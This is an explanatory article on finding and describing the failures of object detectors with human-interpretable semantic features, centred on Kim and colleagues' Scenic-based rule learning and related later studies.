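# Semantic, human-interpretable features for debugging learned perception models

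## What are semantic features, and why debug a perception model with them?

A perception model is a learned model, usually a neural network, that turns sensor data into statements about a scene. For example, it might use camera images, a common input, to report that a car is ahead on the left or that a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb. Developers use perception models in driver assistance, robotics and medical imaging, and all of these models make errors. Debugging one means finding the circumstances in which it errs, so that its developers can gather the training data it lacked or keep the system out of conditions it cannot handle.

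A semantic feature is a property of a scene or object that a person can name and check, such as distance, weather, a car's colour or its occlusion (how much of the car is hidden). The brightness of a single pixel is not a semantic feature, because people don't describe streets that way. Debugging with semantic features means describing a model's failures in these terms, for example that it misses dark cars at close range in the early morning, whereas the raw record is only a folder of images the model got wrong.

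### How developers score a detector

An object detector is a perception model that takes an image and returns a list of bounding boxes. Each box is a rectangle with a class, such as "car", and a confidence score. Developers evaluate the detector by comparing its boxes with the ground truth, which is the set of correct boxes provided by human annotators or by the simulator that produced the image.

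Two boxes around the same car almost never coincide exactly, so the comparison needs a measure of overlap. The usual one is intersection-over-union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If two squares 100 pixels wide are offset sideways by 30 pixels, they share 7,000 pixels and together cover 13,000, so their IoU is 0.54. If the offset is 40 pixels, the IoU is 0.43. Under the common threshold of 0.5, only the first prediction counts as a correct detection.

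A predicted box that matches a real object is a true positive (TP). A box that matches nothing is a false positive (FP), and so is a second box on a car that another box has already matched. A real object without a matching box is a false negative (FN). A badly placed box therefore costs the detector twice, once as a false positive and once as a false negative for the car it should have enclosed. Three ratios follow from these counts:

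- Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of predicted boxes that are right.
- Recall is TP / (TP + FN), the share of real objects that the detector found.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Debugging usually requires labelling each case as correct or incorrect. *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach* (Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2019) labels an image correct if the detector's F1 score on it exceeds 0.8, and incorrect otherwise. If a detector makes no other mistakes, missing one car out of four gives a score of 0.86 and passes, while missing one out of three gives exactly 0.8 and fails. F1 also doesn't account for which car was missed, so an image can pass even if the missed car was about to cause a collision.

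Other researchers score objects instead of images. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a method from Apple, treats each correctly detected object, missed object, false box and misplaced box as a separate unit, and uses the whole image only for failures that affect all of it. This matters because many semantic features belong to one object. If a street has nine visible cars and one hidden behind a van, "occluded" describes the hidden car much better than it describes the image.

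Lowering a detector's confidence threshold lets more boxes through, which tends to raise recall and reduce precision. Benchmarks summarise this trade-off across all thresholds in a single number, average precision (AP). AP is useful for ranking detectors but doesn't show a developer what to repair.

### The cost of looking at errors one by one

Looking through the failed images works well for a few dozen errors, but a modern driving project collects too much data to review this way. NVIDIA's *PhysicalAI Autonomous Vehicles NCore* (2026) is a subset of a larger driving dataset, which has 306,152 clips, or 1,700 hours, from 25 countries. Each clip in the subset has seven camera recordings and one from a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances and returns a 3D point cloud. If the full dataset has the same layout, it holds about 11,900 hours of video, which would take one person roughly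 six working years to watch without pausing or rewinding. The reviewer would also have to check the point clouds, which are harder to read by eye than photographs.

Even a single incident can produce too much data to read. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes work with Volvo's driverless mining trucks, where a few minutes of driving can produce gigabytes of recordings. The accompanying fault report often gives only a symptom and a time, which may be several minutes late. The paper's system has to locate the fault and condense the recording into a short timeline before engineers or language models can work with it.

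Zhang and colleagues report how long careful human review took for a test collection of about 12,000 images. Three senior researchers studied the errors of several models and described 42 kinds of failure. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching individual errors to those descriptions and correcting the outlines of the objects, or about seven and a half minutes per image, not counting the researchers' time. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025), a study of rare failures in vehicle detection, rejects individual inspection as "not scalable" and instead uses a language model to write a caption for each failed image.

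### What a heatmap leaves open

A different shortcut is to use attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to a model's output and display the result as a heatmap, also called a saliency map. Developers have used these maps for years, and they can help reveal problems. For example, a bright patch on the hospital's name tag in an X-ray is a good reason to suspect that the model is relying on the tag.

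But a heatmap shows only which parts of an image influenced the model, not which properties of those parts mattered. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker. The heatmap marks the bird's black eye and the red stripe on its head, but doesn't show whether the stripe's colour, its shape or both mattered. For other species too, the maps nearly always mark the head or upper body. The viewer has to infer which property the model used, and may be wrong. Kim and colleagues raise the same objection for driving, where attribution identifies pixels but a human must still judge which feature of the scene they represent. The problem is worse when a detector misses a car, because there is no box to explain.

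Putting the heatmap into words does not solve the problem either. *AUTHENTICATION* gave heatmaps of failed images to a vision-capable language model and asked what might have misled the detector. One resulting caption attributed the failure to attention spread too widely over the road and landscape. This only restates the heatmap, so a developer could not use it to decide which photographs to collect next.

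Experiments with people are also discouraging. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to depend on a planted cue: a text tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background. They then asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. None of the three kinds of explanation tested helped participants catch a defective model if they didn't know that planted cues were possible. Among participants who did know, only one kind helped, and only for visible cues. It measures how strongly a concept chosen in advance, such as "stripes", influences the output. This kind of explanation is phrased in terms of a nameable property, but someone has to think of the property first.

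The most recent large test concerns medical images. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) examined 303,768 decisions by each of two classifiers at the hospital that supplied the training data and at two external sites. They measured how far each heatmap concentrated on the chest and tested whether this plausibility score helped separate correct decisions from incorrect ones. They measured performance as the probability that a correct decision scores higher than an incorrect one, which is 0.5 for a useless score. Adding heatmap plausibility to an error detector based on the model's own confidence never raised that probability by more than 0.011. For one classifier, more plausible heatmaps were slightly more common with errors at the training hospital, but with correct decisions at the site in Vietnam. Both models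 classify whole images and do not draw boxes, so the numbers do not carry over directly to object detectors, but they are evidence against treating a sensible-looking heatmap as a sign that the output is correct.

### From one failure to a population of failures

A heatmap explains a single prediction, but a developer deciding what to fix needs to know about patterns across many predictions, such as whether the detector generally misses cars of a certain colour or on a certain stretch of road. Kim and colleagues call explanations of such patterns "population-level". In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish local explanations from systematic weaknesses.

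Explanations of individual errors can't be combined into a population-level explanation without data on the cases the model got right. Suppose 60 of 100 missed cars are dark. If 60% of the cars in the test set are dark, colour makes no difference. If only 20% are dark, colour looks like a serious problem. This comparison requires the colour of every car in the test set, including those the detector found.

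Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai made this kind of comparison by hand in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* (2012). They analysed two families of detectors on a public collection of about 10,000 photographs with 20 object categories. For seven of the categories, one of the researchers labelled how heavily each object was occluded, which of its parts were visible and from which side it was photographed. They took size and aspect ratio from the existing bounding boxes.

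They first had to repair the metric. Precision depends on how many objects there are to find. With a recall of 0.5 and 50 false boxes, a detector has a precision of 0.5 if the test set contains 100 objects and of 0.91 if it contains 1,000. Comparing a small group of heavily occluded aeroplanes with a large group of unobstructed ones would mostly reflect the sizes of the groups. Hoiem and colleagues therefore replaced the true number of objects with a constant N, the same for every group:

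normalised precision = (recall × N) / (recall × N + number of false boxes)

With this correction, one detector's average score was 0.49 on unobstructed aeroplanes and 0.00 on heavily occluded ones. But heavily occluded objects were rare, so detecting occluded objects as easily as unoccluded ones would have raised overall AP by at most 0.05. Better detection of small objects could have raised it by about 0.17. Size was also the best single explanation of which objects went undetected, but it accounted for only 20% of the uncertainty (measured as entropy) about whether a detector would find a given object. Less intuitively, very large objects were often hard to detect because the edge of the picture cut them off, and one detector did best on cats when only the head was visible.

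Both detectors date from before deep learning dominated the field, so their figures are out of date. The approach was also limited because it relied on one person's labels, covered seven categories and mostly examined one property at a time. Later tools automated a related task. *TIDE* (2020) sorts a detector's mistakes into six types and measures how much each type separately lowers overall performance. A developer can use it to see what kinds of mistakes the detector makes, such as a wrong class or a misplaced box, but not in what kinds of scenes it makes them.

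### The problem stated formally

Kim and colleagues put the task into a form that a computer can search. It has four ingredients:

- a vector of semantic features *f* = (*f*₁, …, *f*ₙ), in which each *f*ᵢ takes its value from a domain *D*ᵢ, such as all hours of the day or a list of weather types;
- a process *g* that turns a feature vector into sensor data, for example a simulator that renders an image;
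- the perception model *h*, which turns the sensor data into predictions;
- an evaluation *e*, which compares the predictions with the ground truth and returns "correct" or "incorrect".

The feature space is the set of all combinations of values, *D*₁ × … × *D*ₙ. The task is to choose a subset *d*ᵢ of each domain so that, for feature vectors drawn from the region *d*₁ × … × *d*ₙ, the probability

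P( *e*(*h*(*g*(*f*))) = incorrect )

is as high as possible. The same search with "correct" as the target finds the conditions in which the model is dependable.

A region of this shape translates directly into a rule, meaning a condition on semantic features or, more often, several joined by "and". For example, one rule from Gannamaneni and colleagues selects male pedestrians with more than 90% of the body hidden. A weakness that occurs both in fog at long range and in sunshine at close range needs two rules, because a single "and" rule that covered both situations would also include others.

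Semantic features shrink the space to search. In the case study by Kim and colleagues, an image measured 1920 by 1200 pixels, or about 6.9 million colour values. The features for a scene with one car were the car's model, colour, heading and position, plus the weather and the time of day, or around nine numbers. The feature space is still large. With 14 weather types, 14 car models and 24 hours, those three features alone allow 4,704 combinations, more than most test sets could cover even once, so a useful rule has to generalise to many untested combinations.

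Taken literally, the maximisation has a useless solution, because a tiny region around a single known failure can reach a probability close to 1. Kim and colleagues therefore ranked candidate rules on scenes held back from the search, first by how often a rule's prediction was correct, then by how many scenes it covered, and finally by how few features it used. Gannamaneni and colleagues warn that a group made up of every known error is also useless, since it has an error rate of 100% but adds nothing to the list of errors. A person must be able to state the condition that defines the group without knowing the outcomes.

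Using the formula also requires knowing *f*. In a simulator, the developer knows *f* because they set the features, and *g* produces the image from them. With photographs, the real world takes the place of *g*, and the developer has to infer the features from the image. Gannamaneni and colleagues consider human labelling too slow and expensive for large datasets.

### A worked example

Suppose a detector makes errors on 200 of the 1,000 scenes in a test set. A search returns the rule "nearest car closer than 10 metres and time before 8:00". The rule matches 100 scenes, and the detector makes errors on 60 of them.

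| | Errors | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule applies | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Rule does not apply | 140 | 760 | 900 |
| All scenes | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Rule precision is the share of the cases picked out by a rule that have the predicted outcome, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. Coverage is the share of all cases that the rule picks out, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of all errors that the rule captures, here 60 out of 200, or 30%. Precision and recall are defined as they are for a detector, except that the things to find are errors instead of cars.

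The error rate is 60% under the rule and 20% overall, so a scene that satisfies the rule is three times as likely to be an error as the average scene. The 100 scenes are therefore an error slice, which is a set of cases that share a describable property and on which the model errs more often than it does overall. Zhang and colleagues write the traditional criterion as a difference between the two rates, here 40 percentage points, that must exceed a threshold the developer chooses.

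None of these numbers is enough to judge a rule by itself. A rule that picks out five scenes, all of them errors, has a precision of 100%, but fixing all five would leave 195 of the 200 errors. The rule "any scene" captures every error, but its precision is only 20%, the same as the overall error rate. The rule about near cars in the early morning lies between these extremes, and fixing all of its errors would lower the overall error rate from 20% to 14%. In the study by Hoiem and colleagues, occlusion had a high error rate but low coverage, so it had little effect on the total.

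### Where the features come from

The example assumed that the distance and the hour were already known. A developer can obtain feature values from five sources, and the choice of source determines which failures a rule can describe. Two of the sources involve a vision-language model, which relates images to text and can be used to check whether a description fits a picture. Another is inside the perception model itself. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) distinguishes between cases where the information needed for an answer is not readable from a model's last layer and cases where it is readable there but the model still answers wrongly.

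| Source of features | How a case gets its values | Example | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator settings | The program that builds the scene sets them, as in Kim and colleagues | Fog, 7:30, car 8 metres away | A simulator whose failures resemble those on real roads |
| The model's outputs | A script computes them from the predictions | A box that disappears for one frame and then returns | Errors that leave a trace in the output |
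| Machine-assigned tags | A vision-language model picks from a fixed list, as in Gannamaneni and colleagues | Pedestrian, heavily occluded, dark clothing | Accurate tags, even for small or hidden objects |
| Free-text hypotheses | A vision-language model scores how well a sentence fits each case, as in Zhang and colleagues | "Bicycle lying on the ground" | Good candidate sentences and a reliable judge of fit |
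| The model's internal concepts | A second, simpler model reads them from the internal activations, as in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* | The number of objects in view | Access to the model's internals |

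## How can a scenario program explain a detector's failures?

A scenario program is a short piece of code that defines a probability distribution over scenes and can generate examples of them. Its features come from a simulator's settings. Kim and colleagues (CVPR 2020) use such a program to generate test scenes for a detector, then use a learning algorithm to extract rules that separate the detector's successes from its failures. They write a rule back into the program so that it generates a larger share of failures, or of successes. A developer can read the edited program to see what the failures have in common, and run it to get new examples.

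### Reading a Scenic program

The programs are written in Scenic, a scene-description language that Fremont, Yue and colleagues introduced in *Scenic* (2019). They designed it because purely random scenes make poor test data. If a computer places a dozen cars at random, some will face sideways and others will overlap. A useful program leaves some things to chance but keeps the scene plausible.

In the first of the four scenarios Kim and colleagues studied, a car juts out illegally from a striped traffic island at the entrance to an elevated road. The scenario's program has nine statements, in which `ego` is the car that carries the camera.

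| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `param time = (6*60, 18*60)` | The time, in minutes after midnight, is equally likely to be anything from 6:00 to 18:00 |
| `ego = Car at -209.091 @ -686.231` | The camera car stands at a fixed point on the map |
| `spot = OrientedPoint on visible curb` | Pick a random point on the part of the traffic island that the camera can see |
| `badAngle = (-90, 90) deg` | Pick a random angle of up to 90 degrees to either side |
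| `otherCar = Car at spot, facing badAngle relative to ego.heading` | Put a second car on that point, turned by that angle from the camera car's direction |
| `require otherCar in ego.visibleRegion` | The whole of the second car must be in view |
| `require ((angle to otherCar) - ego.heading) < 0` | It must be in the right half of the view (Scenic measures angles anticlockwise, so right is negative) |
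| `require (distance from ego.position to otherCar) >= 5` | It must be at least 5 metres away |
| `require (distance from ego.position to otherCar) <= 20` | It must be at most 20 metres away |

The time, the point and the angle are random, so each run gives a different scene. An interval in brackets means a uniform distribution, which newer versions of Scenic write as `Range(-90, 90)`. The program doesn't specify the weather or the second car's model and colour. According to Kim and colleagues, unspecified features also vary, with every value equally likely.

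The second car's position and direction depend on the camera car, as they would in an ordinary description. Scenic has many such expressions, and some depend on each other. For example, placing a car half a metre to the left of a kerb requires the car's width, which depends on its model. Scenic works out the order in which to choose these values, so the programmer doesn't have to.

Scenic draws a complete scene and discards it if it violates any of the program's `require` statements or a built-in requirement, such as that two objects can't overlap. If a program draws *x* uniformly between 0 and 1 and then requires *x* > 0.5, the remaining values are uniform between 0.5 and 1. To test a rule, a user can add it to the program as a requirement. The new scenes then follow the original distribution restricted to scenes that satisfy the rule, so the detector's error rate on the new images directly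 estimates the rule's precision.

Filtering is slow when few scenes pass. For the reasonable scenarios Fremont and colleagues tried, each scene took at most several hundred draws, or a few seconds. If a rule holds much more rarely, it is better to change the distributions themselves, for instance by replacing the full list of car models with a single model.

### From hand-written variants to an automatic search

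Fremont and colleagues had already used Scenic to manually debug SqueezeDet, a neural network that detects objects in driving images in real time. In one image it reported three cars where there was only one, for a precision of 33.3%. The researchers wrote several programs that each kept most of the scene fixed and varied the rest, and generated 150 images from each. Varying the car's model and colour raised precision to 80.3%, but varying the background raised it only to 50.5%, so the background seemed to matter least. Further variants suggested that the viewing angle and the car's closeness contributed to the error.

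Replacing a tenth of the training images with new images of close cars raised precision on a general test set from 82.9% to 87.4%, while recall fell slightly, from 92.7% to 91.6%. Replacing the same number with cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the image on which the detector originally failed lowered precision to 78.7%, presumably because the detector overfit to that one image.

This approach depends on someone guessing which features to vary. Kim and colleagues replaced the guessing with a search, and started from a whole distribution of scenes instead of one failure:

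1. Scenic samples a set of feature vectors from the program.
2. The video game *Grand Theft Auto V* (GTA-V) renders each one as an image and supplies the ground-truth boxes.
3. SqueezeDet, which the researchers had trained on 10,000 other images from the game, looks for cars in each image.
4. Each image gets the label "correct" or "incorrect", depending on whether its F1 score exceeds 0.8.
5. A learning algorithm looks for rules that predict the label from the features.
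6. The researchers write the best rules into copies of the program, one for successes and one for failures.
7. The copies can generate new images for testing or retraining the detector.

GTA-V gives each car's map coordinates and heading, and from these the researchers also computed two new features: the distance between the two cars and the difference between their headings. This helps because the rules compare one feature at a time with a threshold. A single threshold on distance can describe a circle with a 9-metre radius around the camera, which thresholds on the two coordinates can only approximate with rectangles.

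The F1 threshold is easiest to meet in the fourth scenario, the only one with four cars in view, where the detector can miss one car and still pass. That probably contributes to the scenario's low error rate.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) bases the label on the driving task instead. In its example, a car has stopped ahead, and a missed detection counts as hazardous only inside a defined region of interest. The tracking software loses the stopped car after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. Learning a rule from labels like these, rather than from F1 scores, would make it describe dangerous conditions instead of conditions in which the boxes are poor.

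### Decision trees and anchors

Kim and colleagues extracted rules in two ways. The first was to train a decision tree, which repeatedly splits groups of scenes in two, using one feature for each split. To choose a split, the algorithm tries the available features and thresholds and keeps the combination that leaves the groups least mixed. A common measure of mixing is Gini impurity, 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of errors in a group. It is 0 when a group has all errors or none, and 0.5 when half are errors.

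Suppose 35 of 100 scenes produce errors, which gives an impurity of 0.455. A split at 10 metres produces 40 near scenes with 28 errors and 60 far scenes with 7. The two groups have impurities of 0.42 and 0.21, and their average, weighted by group size, is 0.29. If no other split gives a lower average, the tree uses this one.

Each path from the top of the tree to an end point gives a rule that joins the conditions along the path with "and". Every scene reaches exactly one end point, so the tree covers the whole feature space. If errors are rare, though, a tree can score well by predicting success everywhere. Kim and colleagues reweighted the labels to counter this.

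The other method was anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had published in 2018. An anchor explains one prediction by giving a condition that is sufficient for it. Let *x* be the scene to explain, *f* the model and *A* a rule that *x* satisfies. *A* is an anchor if, for randomly varied scenes *z*,

P( *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) | *z* satisfies *A* ) ≥ τ

where τ is a chosen level such as 0.95. In other words, if the features named in the rule stay within its limits, the others can change and the prediction will nearly always stay the same. The search begins with an empty rule, which every scene satisfies. It adds conditions that are true of *x*, such as "closer than 9 metres", samples scenes that satisfy each candidate rule, and continues with the most promising candidates until one reaches the required level. If several do, it prefers the one with the highest coverage.

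This search needs many predictions, and rendering a new image for each would be very slow. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, to predict "correct" or "incorrect" directly from the features. They ran the anchor search on this forest, using it as a fast surrogate for the game and the detector together. However, the guarantee applies only to the surrogate. An anchor can be sufficient for the forest to predict a failure even if the detector works well on those scenes, so the rule still needs testing on images rendered by the game.

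The decision tree was better suited to explaining successes, and the anchor search to explaining failures. Successes were the majority in all four scenarios and filled large parts of the feature space, which a tree can mark off with a few splits. Failures were fewer and more scattered. At the overall error rate, the detector would have failed on only about 100 of the 950 training images in the fourth scenario. A tree that tries to separate all the failures at once tends to produce groups that mix failures with successes. The anchor search starts from one failure and narrows the conditions around it, so it can find a small region where failures are common, though that region may be very small.

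The results mostly follow this pattern. In every scenario, the better of the two tree variants produced success rules with a higher F1 score than the better anchor variant did. F1 here measures the rule, not the detector. In the first scenario, the reported scores imply that the basic tree rule captured about 63% of the successes and the basic anchor about 24%. For failures, anchors did best in three of the four scenarios. Kim and colleagues attribute the exception, the second scenario, to pedestrians that the game added on its own.

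### Using the detector's activations

Both methods treat the detector as a black box, using only its outputs. Kim and colleagues also tried a white-box variant. They recorded which units in one of SqueezeDet's intermediate layers were on or off for each image, and trained a decision tree to predict from these activations whether the detector would succeed or fail. Each path through the tree is an activation pattern, such as one unit on and two others off.

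Developers can't interpret a pattern like this, so the researchers used it only to refine the labels. They split the "correct" images by whether they showed the pattern most associated with success, and the "incorrect" images by whether they showed a failure pattern. They then extracted rules for the four new labels from the same semantic features as before. They reasoned that images that activate the detector similarly might also have more in common as scenes, and so be easier to describe.

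This often worked for successes. It raised the anchor rule's precision from 72.7% to 89.4% in the first scenario and from 65.2% to 79.4% in the third. The tree rules gained less, and the one for the first scenario became slightly less precise.

Using the activations usually made the rules for failures worse. The success patterns had a support of 51% to 82%, roughly the share of correct images that showed them, but no failure pattern had more than 28%. In the fourth scenario, such low support would leave only about 20 training images for learning the refined failure label. The tree rule learned with activations produced errors in 9.9% of new images there, slightly below the original program's 10.4%.

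### Results in the four scenarios

Kim and colleagues generated 950 training images and 950 test images for each scenario. They measured the precision of success rules on the test images. This did not work for failure rules, which captured very few of the test set's failures and sometimes none, so they wrote each failure rule into the program, generated 500 new images and counted the errors. The table gives the best rule of each kind.

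| Scenario | Best success rule | Correct, before and with rule | Best failure rule | Incorrect, before and with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Car juts out from a traffic island | *x* coordinate at least −198.1 | 65.3% → 89.4% | *x* at most −200.76, distance at most 8.84 m, model Pranger | 34.7% → 87.2% |
| 2. One car hides another at a junction | After 7:30, weather not "neutral", first car at least 11.3 m away and one of eight models | 72.3% → 82.3% | After 7:30, weather not "neutral", first car closer than 11.3 m | 27.7% → 44.9% |
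| 3. Three cars merge, with the sun behind them | First car's red value at least 74.5 and heading at least 220.3° | 61.7% → 79.4% | "Neutral" weather, before 8:00, first car's heading at most 218.08°, third car's red value at most 95 | 38.3% → 83.4% |
| 4. Nearest car swerves into the lane, three others in view | First car one of eight models | 89.6% → 96.2% | Three cars each of one given model, plus three colour ranges | 10.4% → 57.3% |

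With 500 images, chance moves these failure rates by only about four percentage points either way, so all four rules describe conditions in which this detector really did worse. Each reported figure is from the best of four methods, which makes the figures a little optimistic, but the larger increases are far too big to come from that selection.

The first scenario gives the clearest explanation. The detector did badly when the other car was near and well when it was farther away. The success rule has a condition on the *x* coordinate, which at this spot on the map amounted to a distance of more than about 11 metres, and the failure rule also includes a short distance. Kim and colleagues call this result counterintuitive, since a near car is larger in the image, but it agrees with what Fremont and colleagues had found by hand with the same type of detector.

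In the second scenario, the success rule and the failure rule contain the same conditions on time and weather, so these conditions can't explain why the detector succeeds on one group and fails on the other. The useful part of the failure rule is the distance, and the rest is probably left over from earlier splits in the tree. Even when new images met the whole failure rule, the detector was correct on more than half of them. A developer who read each condition as a cause would waste time investigating the weather.

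The rules also apply only to the settings that produced them. Each program fixed the camera's location and direction, so a heading of 220.3° on the game's map corresponds to one view of the merging cars. On another road, the same heading could show a different side of a car.

### How compact and general are the rules?

Only some of the rules that Kim and colleagues describe as compact are short, such as the single condition on a coordinate. The failure rule for the fourth scenario is much more specific. It requires the first car to be a Patriot, the second a Ninef and the third a Baller. It also limits the first car's green value to between 92.25 and 158 and its blue value to at most 84.25, and limits the third car's red value to between 178 and 224.

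If all these features are uniform and independent, the rule's coverage is easy to calculate. Each car has one chance in 14 of being the required model, and the colour ranges keep about 26%, 33% and 18% of the possible values:

(1/14)³ × 0.26 × 0.33 × 0.18 ≈ 1/180,000

The exact figure depends on the assumed car models and colours. Fremont and colleagues' Scenic library for the same game used 13 car models and took its default colours from real-world statistics. Using 13 models instead of 14 would give one scene in about 140,000. Realistic colours would change the figure again, but its order of magnitude would probably stay the same.

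A random set of 950 scenes would most likely contain no match, but the training set must have contained the scene from which the anchor search started. The rule therefore probably describes the surroundings of one failure. It also applies beyond that one image, because 57.3% of the new images were errors too. But it would account for only about one in 30,000 of the detector's errors in this scenario, and fixing all of those errors would not visibly change the overall error rate.

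The paper lists the proportion of the feature space that each scenario's best failure rule covers, but this can't be the share of scenes that satisfy the rule. For the fourth scenario, the listed figure is 87.1%. If 87.1% of scenes satisfied the rule and the detector failed on 57.3% of those, it would fail on at least 49.9% of all scenes, but its overall error rate was 10.4%. In general, the share of scenes that satisfy a rule can't exceed the overall error rate divided by the rule's precision, and all four published figures exceed this limit.

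| Scenario | Published coverage | Highest share of scenes the error rates allow | Share of scenes if the features are uniform and independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.2% | 40% | At most 7%, from the car model alone |
| 2 | 95.6% | 62% | At most 81%, from time and weather alone |
| 3 | 89.8% | 46% | At most 0.4%, before the limit on heading |
| 4 | 87.1% | 18% | 0.0006% |

The published figures may instead be averages over features, where each feature contributes the share of its range that the failure rule leaves open. A scene with four cars has several dozen features, and the rule for the fourth scenario restricts only six, so the unrestricted features would keep the average high. This calculation would roughly reproduce the figures for the second, third and fourth scenarios, but not the first. Such an average shows that a rule restricts few features, but not how often the rule applies,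 which depends on the product of the shares.

The success rule for the fourth scenario is more helpful for finding failures. It covers eight of the 14 models for the first car, and the detector was wrong on only 3.8% of the matching scenes. The other six models are a bus, two pickups and three large sport utility vehicles. If all models are equally common, these six have an error rate of about 19% and account for nearly four-fifths of all errors. The rule "the nearest car is a large vehicle" has much lower precision than the anchor, but a developer could use it to decide which training images to add. Ranking rules by precision before coverage, as Kim and colleagues did, favours narrower rules like the anchor.

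### Scenario programs after 2020

Developers can also use a scenario program without a rule learner. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested an experimental Boeing system that steers a plane along a runway. A neural network estimates the plane's position from a camera on the wing, and a conventional controller steers the plane. A Scenic program varied the plane's starting position and direction, the clouds, the rain and the time of day in a flight simulator. The plane had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there. It did so in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs, and left the runway in 9.1%.

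With so few features, the researchers could find the patterns by plotting the results against each one. The system did badly in the early morning and at an intersection with another runway. It was also unreliable on clear afternoons, which was harder to explain because the runway was brightly lit. In the images, the researchers noticed that the plane's own shadow came into view shortly after noon and was much fainter under cloud. They wrote a program that kept the sky clear and varied only the time of day, and ran it with and without shadows. The fluctuations disappeared when the shadows were removed.

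Shadows were not among the program's features, so a rule learner could at best have returned "afternoon and no clouds". A person had to suggest the cause, but the simulator let the researchers remove the shadow and change nothing else. They located the fault in a similar way, by giving the controller the plane's true position instead of the network's estimate. Every failed run they repeated then succeeded. Retraining on images from the general program raised the success rate to 82% but did not fix the failures at the intersection, so the researchers wrote another program that started the plane near it more often.

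The same study extended Scenic so that a search algorithm can choose some of the values, using the results of earlier tests to find failures faster. In an earlier example of such a search, *VERIFAI* (2019) slightly varied a simulated crash scene and found that a network missed traffic cones when the car behind them was orange. However, search deliberately collects more failures than the original distribution would produce, so a rule's precision and coverage in the collected scenes no longer estimate how often it fails or applies in normal use. A developer needs a fresh random sample to measure those rates.

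More recently, *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) applied the approach to vision-language models. Its search over rendered scenes of a car's interior found failures at a substantially higher rate than random testing in both open-source and industrial systems.

In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) used Scenic with the driving simulator CARLA to generate images and asked two small models questions about them. They generated 200 images for each pairing of question and weather, and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the probability of a correct answer. When asked whether a right turn was possible on a clear road, Qwen2-VL, a model from 2024, answered correctly 83.2% of the time in clear weather (interval 78–88%) and 6.0% in heavy rain (3–10%), so chance can't explain the difference.

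This doesn't mean rain is a general weakness of the model. When asked whether the car needed to stop, it did better in rain, with an interval of 79–90% against 49–61% in clear weather. One of its wrong answers about the right turn was that turning was inadvisable because of poor visibility. The model may have seen the road well enough and answered a slightly different question. A rule such as "heavy rain and a question about turning" correctly picks out the errors, but a developer would still have to find out whether they are errors of perception.

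Both models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. The confidence intervals are the more lasting contribution because they can be calculated for any rule that a scenario program can express. The same calculation would give a confidence interval of about 84% to 90% for the failure rate on the 500 images from the first scenario in Kim and colleagues' study.

Other studies control the conditions more tightly. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) tests stop-sign detection in CARLA. The researchers used objects such as an ambulance to hide the sign by different amounts, and looked for the weather settings that mattered most at each level of occlusion. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) keeps the road scenes the same while varying weather and light together, and maps the combinations in which a detector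 reaches a required F1 score. Separate limits for fog and rain would not be enough, because a detector that copes with moderate amounts of either might still fail when they occur together. A map can show how the limit for one condition depends on the other, whereas a rule that joins separate thresholds with "and" accepts every combination within them.

These results all come from simulators, where the rendering itself may cause a failure. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a scenario program as a query to find matching real recordings.

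### Letting language models write the programs

Writing the scenario program, the first step, requires knowledge of both Scenic and the simulator. Language models can now do much of this work from a description in plain English, but the first difficulty is getting a program that runs. *David vs. Goliath* (Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Xu in which only 9% of programs compiled when a model received no examples. After training on the task, a small model produced programs that compiled 99.9% of the time, but only 58.7% led to a valid simulation. A program can be grammatically correct and still specify something impossible, such as a car where the map has no road.

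Bauerfeind and colleagues compared 13 models and asked 11 experts to rate programs from five of them. GPT-4o came first, and an open model small enough to run locally reached about 88% of GPT-4o's score. These models are at least a year old, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

Asking a language model for the program in pieces also helps. In *Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026), the model divides a description into the road layout, the camera car's behaviour, the other objects and any restrictions. It then writes the code for each part in turn, using the code already written as context. Of 123 scenarios, most of them from crash studies and vehicle regulations, 94 compiled, compared with 37 and 20 for two older approaches. For common traffic situations, *ScenicRules* (2026) instead uses a conventional generator to build the program from a structured list of the vehicles'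 manoeuvres and positions.

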